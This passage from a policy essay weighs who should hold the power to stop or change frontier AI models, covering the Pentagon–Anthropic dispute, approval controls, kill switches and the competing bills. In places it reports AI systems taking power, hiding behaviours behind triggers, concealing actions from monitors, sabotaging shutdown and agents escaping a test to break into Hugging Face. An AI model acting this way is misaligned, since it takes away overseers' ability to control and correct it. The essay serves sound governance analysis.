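Guarding against human plotters might also make it harder to deal with dangerous AI. If changing a model takes several approvals, a developer may be slower to repair one that has begun to act against its users. But the two dangers can reinforce each other. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily have other humans control it, which would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself.

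Nobody can give a reliable probability for such a coup. The case for precautions depends more on how little extra work they require, since developers already have good commercial reasons to know who changed their models and when.

### The Pentagon's dispute over Claude

The fear that a supplier might alter a model was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

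On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day of Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March.

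The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their officials, not a company, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

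Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. It accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch. It also told the Pentagon it did not object to Claude's use in the operation Anthropic's executive had asked about. Its restrictions were contract terms, and it had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing the Pentagon's prompts.

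Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under a law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

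On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a second designation by two votes to one. This designation rests on a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly, covering the danger that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that good intentions make no difference. It also held that Anthropic's lack of a kill switch was not decisive, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deception and subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

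The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling was also still in effect in late September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

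The technical case for the Pentagon's worry is weak for a copy it already runs and stronger for the next version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests were not enough. Hubinger's experiment suggests they might not be enough because a test can miss a behaviour with an unusual trigger. But this is equally true for every other developer's models, so it does not justify singling out Anthropic.

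The Pentagon wanted a different contract and did not ask Anthropic to retrain Claude. Still, the threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how a government might pressure a developer into removing a restriction. The public learned of this demand because Anthropic refused it openly. If a company quietly agreed to alter its model, the public might never find out.

### Controlling who can make a change

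The simplest way to guard against inspectors secretly changing a model is to give them read-only access, with a separate copy for tests that require retraining. Inspectors can learn a lot from reading alone. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. However, the teams knew that something was wrong with the model, which an ordinary inspector would not know.

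Developers can also require several people to approve each change. Each model file has a short "fingerprint", calculated from its contents, which changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. After evaluators have tested a version, the approvers sign its fingerprint electronically, and the developer's servers load only files whose fingerprints have enough signatures. The standing instructions and filters need the same protection, because Grok's behaviour changed without any change to its weights. The fingerprint proves only that the model in use is the one the evaluators tested, so it would not reveal a hidden behaviour that they missed.

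Stopping a model should require fewer approvals than changing it. Suppose three people hold approval powers, each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and each can be reached within an hour 95% of the time. If a change needs all three, the chance that all are corrupt is only 0.1%, but the chance of reaching them all in time is 86%. A delay is tolerable for a change but could be disastrous for a stop. If any one of them can order a stop, somebody is almost always available, but there is a 27% chance that at least one is corrupt and could order a wrongful stop. The others would be able to see a wrongful stop and reverse it. These figures assume that the three people are independent. Three managers who report to the same chief executive are not, so at least one approver should come from outside the company.

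Public logs would help outsiders notice changes that the approvers should have refused. After the Grok incident, xAI promised to publish the chatbot's standing instructions and to make it harder for employees to change them without review. A fuller log could list each version's fingerprint, the date it came into use, who approved it and why. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs. The companies that vouch for websites' identities record each certificate in them, and nobody can quietly edit the entries, so a website's owner can discover a forged certificate. A public AI log would show that a model had changed but not what the change did, and publishing some details would help attackers, so independent auditors would need access to a more detailed version.

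Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for hidden loyalties and advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Having several suppliers makes it less damaging if a model is wrongly stopped or secretly changed, and it would also have reduced the Pentagon's fear of depending on Anthropic. However, it costs more, and it helps less if the suppliers share the same weakness.

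### When the off switch is the target

A bill in Congress would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by lawyers and technologists, argues that such a mechanism would not solve the problem of rogue AI and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. An attacker who gained control of the switch could disable a model that hospitals or power companies rely on.

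An emergency switch for AI would attract intruders seeking to misuse it, as wiretapping systems have. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, intruders used a wiretapping function built into Vodafone's network equipment, meant for lawful police use, to listen to the prime minister and about 100 other people.

But the objection is stronger against some designs than others. The developer of a served model can already stop serving it, so a duty to keep that ability adds little for an attacker to exploit. A remote switch in a government office would give attackers a new way in, and so would one built into every copy that customers run themselves. A safer design would have the government send its order to named people at the developer, who would confirm that it is genuine and carry it out through the company's own controls. This would take longer than using a remote switch, but regular practice would shorten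 the delay and show whether the controls still work.

A similar dispute has arisen over AI chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export, because smugglers were getting the chips into China despite export controls. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, wanted to go further and stop chips from starting up in places where they weren't licensed to operate.

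A location check can use the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delay could explain it. The check works only if nobody extracts the chip's key and uses it elsewhere.

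Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected kill switches in August 2025, shortly after China's internet regulator summoned it to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold there. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden switch in hardware would be a permanent weakness outside the owner's control. He accepted software features that owners choose to use, such as one that remotely locks a lost phone. That December, Nvidia said it had developed optional monitoring software that could help data centre owners see where their chips were.

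Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers would hesitate to buy chips that the US government could turn off, but the security point is sound. While a software company can repair a flaw overnight, one in hardware may last as long as the chip, and a single stolen key might disable machines in many data centres at once. Location checks carry less of this risk because they only gather information. A switch that turns chips off would be a crude power to intervene, because it would stop everything the chips were running, including other customers' harmless models.

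## Who should hold the power to intervene in frontier AI

The developer usually has to carry out any restriction on a served model, but someone else could have the right to order it. American politicians proposed several candidates for that role in 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills before Congress in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Other proposals would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security, the courts or California.

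| Candidate | Knowledge of the model | Speed | Independence from the developer | Accountability | Scope for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and its board | Highest | Minutes | None | To shareholders | Keeping a profitable danger on the market |
| Private verifier | High, if it has access | Hours or days | Weak while the developer pays it | Through its licence and contracts | Selling leniency |
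| Government evaluator | High on tests, lower on company practice | Hours or days | Good, unless access is voluntary | To a minister | Small without a power to block |
| Specialist regulator | Grows with experience | Hours to months | Moderate | To the legislature and courts | Moderate |
| Security department or head of government | Secret intelligence, but few model specialists | Hours | Strong, though politics may interfere | To voters, and slowly to courts | Greatest, including punishing critics |
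| Court | Only what the parties present | Days to months | Strongest | Through appeals and published reasons | Small |
| State government | Limited by staff | Hours to months | Varies with the state's economic interest | To that state's voters only | Moderate, with effects on people elsewhere |

### Developers and their boards

A developer can intervene in its own model faster than an outsider can, for example by adding a filter. It also has good reason to avoid false alarms, because it loses customers when it stops a safe model. But it has a reason to leave a dangerous model running too, because stopping it would lose the same customers, while other people would suffer much of the harm if it kept running.

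Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, organised opposition to leaving the decision with companies. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked Congress to have the government set binding safety standards.

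Defenders of company control can answer that liability would correct the incentive. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would give a developer a stronger reason to stop a dangerous model early, but no company can pay for damage greater than its assets. Liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters, which are the main reason to want an intervention power.

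ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, would use developers' knowledge without giving them sole control. Each developer would have to publish a trigger rule stating the conditions under which it would stop developing or deploying a model, and the government could penalise it for ignoring those conditions. Developers would have a reason to set the conditions too loosely, so the government would also set minimum standards, and revisions to those standards could never lower the margin of safety.

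### Private verifiers

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, considers having independent verification organisations govern model releases. They might balance safety against commercial needs better than officials would, and make the decision somewhat less subject to White House politics. But the companies they judge would pay them, and as private firms, they would have more trouble getting access to classified information.

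The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, gives verifiers a smaller role. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier and give it access to their unredacted records. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary would then decide whether to issue an emergency order.

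The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Claimants could recover damages only for death or serious injury caused by a verifier's wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade firms to enter a risky new market, but ARI argues that nothing could be worse for safety than a thriving verification industry that is immune from liability for its own negligence. The bill's main substitute for lawsuits is that a verifier must lose its licence if models it cleared prove inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Losing a licence would be a serious penalty, but much less so for a firm about to leave the business.

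ARI's safeguards resemble those in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, a cap would limit the share of a verifier's revenue that came from any one developer, and verifiers would rotate. In a mature market, the developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. Even then, only the government could impose binding consequences.

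Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, wants verification organisations to examine the company as a whole. In replies to his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, readers argue that a model changes too often to be a sensible unit of regulation. Their main objection is that auditing a company against a framework it wrote itself is circular. According to one reader, Ball concedes the circularity and expects frameworks to improve with experience. His approach suits routine inspection, because poor management can make all of a company's models less safe. It is less useful in an emergency, when someone has to decide what to do about one model.

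### Government evaluators

OpenAI's "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI" framework of 2 June 2026 would make testing by CAISI, the American government evaluator, compulsory before release. But Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

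There is a reasonable case for both limits. Developers may be more candid with an evaluator that cannot block their models. The deadline prevents an understaffed agency from blocking models by falling behind, but it also lets a government weaken the test by underfunding the agency. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and recommends at least $100 million a year.

The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have provided that amount from 2027 to 2029. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal government scale, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. CAISI would have evaluated models and licensed verifiers. But Sexton notes that neither this draft nor the July FRONTIER Act required anyone to decide, before a model reached the public, whether to block it.

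OpenAI's framework could keep its deadline without making release automatic. For example, it could extend the deadline by two weeks if CAISI had already found a specific danger, and let the developer proceed if CAISI had found nothing. Someone other than CAISI would still have to decide what to do about the danger.

### A specialist regulator

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to hold the power to intervene. In an essay published eight days after OpenAI's framework, he proposed that outside assessors test frontier models and that the government be able to block or reverse the deployment of any model that fails. Khan compares the plan to the FAA's testing of aircraft. Two days after the essay, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline, with no such law in place.

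Two of the bills in Congress come close to Amodei's plan. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use, and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

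A regulator can learn from one case to the next and choose a measure milder than a ban. Wills makes a similar argument for supervising AI developers the way banks are supervised. The power to refuse release matters most for models whose developers plan to publish the weights. If the weights will stay private, a regulator can more safely allow release and tighten the safeguards later.

Experience with banks and aircraft suggests that regulators may act too late on problems they know about. Deadlines and a second inspector can reduce that risk. If models need approval before release, a cautious regulator can also delay a useful one for months without anyone noticing what the public has lost. Large developers can withstand such delays better than a new competitor can, so Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in how strict the system becomes.

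Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department also limits its independence. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the department's Under Secretary for AI Security before making a finding but can overrule the advice. The president can dismiss the Secretary, and the present Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the June order against Anthropic. A legislature could require publication of the Under Secretary's advice whenever the Secretary rejects it, much as France separated its nuclear experts' advice from the regulator's decision.

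### Security departments and heads of government

Security officials work through weekends, can use secret intelligence and have experience acting on incomplete information. The main proposal to give them the power to intervene is the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

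The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to suspend accounts, cut off users or shut down a model. The Secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. But the Secretary must first determine that one of four things has happened outside structured testing:

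- The model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- Its developer or operator lost control of it.

Klaassen and Frazier's questions about kill switches include who would use the power, on what, and when. This bill is fairly clear about the first two, but not about when. Its definition of loss of control includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe an ordinary malfunction. The bill also excludes an evaluator's warning before anything has gone wrong. It might even exclude the Hugging Face attack, which began in a structured test, although the government could argue that a test stops being structured once the agents escape.

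The bill's protections against misuse are weak. A developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The developer can then go to a federal appeals court, but the order stays in force and has no expiry date.

Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies already has too few clear limits, and that this endangers protected expression. A president could, for instance, shut down a model for giving unwelcome answers while citing a security risk. Supporters of an emergency power can reply that if Congress does not define one, officials will improvise it, as they did in June.

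The July FRONTIER Act would define the power to intervene and try to keep officials from improvising. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other order issued for that reason. However, this rule would not clearly have covered the June order, because Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future official could cite the same risk and claim that the rule did not apply. Congress could close this gap by covering every order that restricts a frontier model for safety or security reasons.

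### Courts

Judges are not defending a product or running an election campaign from the White House, and they have to give reasons that a higher court can examine. ARI's blueprint would therefore let senior officials issue an emergency order that takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If the government asks, the order would stay in force while the court considers the case, but it would lapse after a fixed period if the court does not rule.

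The government would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American law, this usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which is less than proof that it is more likely than not. Judges who insisted on more than a 50% chance of danger would release a model with a 40% chance, even though a 5% chance justified a stop in the earlier illustration.

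Judges already decide technical cases about patents and medicines with the help of expert witnesses, and they can appoint a neutral expert. They could use the same help in a dispute about jailbreaks, though critics can fairly doubt that a judge would understand one, especially within a few days. A slow decision matters less if the model is already offline. Secret evidence is a harder problem, because the government may not want to show it to the developer, and a judge who hears only one side is a weaker check.

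The July FRONTIER Act takes almost the opposite approach. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until a final order followed. The developer could ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department, which would have 30 days to decide. These limits would stop a judge from suspending an urgent order too early, but June's 18-day shutdown would have ended before ordinary court review could begin.

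In other respects the FRONTIER Act is more careful than the June order. The Secretary would have to explain the basis for any order, describe any repair that would remove the danger, and set conditions for lifting the restriction. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. A court could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

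### State governments

California can regulate many of the leading developers without waiting for Congress. On 18 November its government published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems in designing their own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their models and independent testing throughout development. Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

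A proposed ballot initiative would go further and create a California AI Safety Commission. Its seven appointed members would certify frontier companies every year, audit them, delay some increases in capability and issue emergency orders. The commission could fine a company up to 20% of its California revenue, according to *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) from the Legislative Analyst's Office. The office expects the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies would pay. This combined design would give an independent body a wider range of powers than any of the federal proposals would.

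An order from one state could affect people in others. A shutdown in California might disable a model that hospitals in Ohio rely on, and Ohio's voters would have no say. States could also make conflicting demands. Orders could be limited to users in the state, but only if the developer can tell where its users are. The commission would also cover only companies that do substantial AI research in California, and the Legislative Analyst's Office warns that some might move that research elsewhere.

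Developers and many Republicans have wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators considered combining such a rule with a federal power to block unsafe models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it would displace so many state laws. Khan warns that under OpenAI's similar plan, Congress could abolish the state rules years before the federal tests that replace them are ready.

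Opinion in Congress has since shifted, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states only from adding duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so it might have allowed a state power to shut down a model. A state with that power could act if federal officials refused to, as the FDIC can when a bank's main supervisor delays.

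### A finding on a Friday evening

At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an evaluator finds that a widely used model gives serious help with an attack on water-treatment plants, even with its normal safeguards on. The evaluator calls the developer. A manager says that rival models give the same help and promises to look into it on Monday.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, in which case each day the model stays in use causes an expected harm of 10. If the danger isn't real, each day of a stop causes users a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 3 a day before anyone acts and 0.7 a day after a full stop. The times below are plausible guesses, and the losses run until 6 p.m. on Monday.

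| Design | Who acts, and when | Expected loss | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined regulator | Its duty officer orders a stop at 10 p.m. on Friday | 2.5 | Trusting a colleague's finding too readily, or hesitating because the regulator had cleared the model |
| Referral to a minister | The minister orders a stop at noon on Monday, after officials have checked the report | 8.4 | Acting too late, or for political reasons |
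| Court order | A judge orders a stop at 6 p.m. on Sunday, after lawyers have spent the weekend on the application | 6.7 | Refusing because the evidence is incomplete, or hearing only the government's side |
| Trigger rule | A second evaluator confirms the result, and a 72-hour stop begins at 9 p.m. on Friday | 2.4 | Stopping a safe model that meets the threshold, or missing a danger that the threshold does not describe |

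Doing nothing has an expected loss of 9, so the minister's Monday order achieves very little. The fast designs do better here because the danger is fairly likely. If the chance of danger were below one in eleven, each day of a stop would add more expected loss than it prevented, and the slower designs would do better.

Delay can also be valuable if people use it to check the evidence. If another evaluator confirmed on Saturday that rival models gave the same help, the minister might decide not to stop this one. The trigger rule would keep the model offline until Monday evening unless someone had the power to cancel the stop.

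The regulator could also order a filter on questions about water systems instead of a full stop, an advantage the table doesn't show. If the filter prevented 90% of the harm and caused users a loss of only 0.1 a day when it was unnecessary, the regulator's expected loss would fall from 2.5 to about 1.5. A trigger rule can require a filter too, but only if its drafters foresaw the problem.

Under the 72-hour limit, a stop that begins at 9 p.m. on Friday ends at 9 p.m. on Monday, which leaves the government one working day to prepare its case. Counting only working days would give the government more time but keep a safe model offline for longer.

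The proposals would allow very different responses if testing revealed a danger on a Friday. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could not order anything, because no incident would have happened outside testing. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI could report the danger but not restrict the model. Under ARI's blueprint, a senior official could stop the model that night.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier could wait until Monday evening to refer the finding, although the Commerce Secretary could act on Friday if he had heard about it by then. To act, the Secretary would also need to find a risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack on a water supply might meet that standard, but many serious crimes would not. The bill requires companies to report a wider range of incidents. *Congress moves at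 tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events.

### A graded allocation

No single candidate would handle both the Friday evening and the months after it well. One option is to divide the power by how severe the measure is and how long it lasts:

1. Several inspectors test the model, including a government evaluator and at least one private verifier. Each can report a serious finding directly to the regulator.
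2. The regulator can immediately order limited measures, such as a filter or a ban on certain users, and must give written reasons.
3. A named senior official can stop the model for 72 hours once a second inspector has confirmed the finding.
4. Only a court can extend the stop, for a fixed period and on substantial evidence.

In the Friday case, the regulator would order a filter that night. If an inspector showed at 9 a.m. on Saturday that attackers could easily bypass the filter, and a second inspector confirmed this, the official could stop the model until Tuesday morning. The government would apply to the court on Monday. The developer could end the matter at any point by fixing the fault and letting the inspectors check the repair.

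The approach borrows most from ARI, but puts more weight on having several inspectors and on trying limited measures first. A single regulator can order a filter based on fairly weak evidence, but taking a model away from millions of people for months requires stronger evidence and a judge with no stake in the earlier decisions.

### The case against the graded allocation

A regulator could evade the third and fourth steps by ordering a "limited" measure that amounts to a stop, as Lutnick's restriction on foreign users did in June. The law could treat any order as a stop if the developer cannot comply without withdrawing the model. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate how hard compliance is, so an inspector would have to check their claims.

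Officials might also issue one 72-hour stop after another. The FRONTIER Act usefully allows a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different. But an official who wants to punish a company could probably find some new fact, and even a single stop could ruin a product launch.

The court might approve almost every request to intervene. The American court that authorises national-security surveillance rejected only about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although it made the government change many others. An AI case should be more contested, because the developer would be in court with its own experts, whereas the target of secret surveillance is not. Judges could also err in the other direction by letting a stop order lapse while the model is still dangerous.

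Perhaps the most serious objection is that four steps need many skilled people. The regulator, the verifiers and the court's experts would all come from the small group that also works for the developers. A country with only a few dozen specialists might do better with one combined regulator, some outside evaluators who can publish, and a right of appeal. Even a rich country would have to rely on the developer's own automatic controls against an agent that spreads within minutes, and none of the four steps can recall published weights.

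The power to intervene may also take effect before inspectors are ready to inform its use. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. In the meantime, the Secretary could stop a model before the evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence were established in the companies. Congress could reduce that risk by funding CAISI first and requiring a second evaluator to confirm the finding behind any early order.
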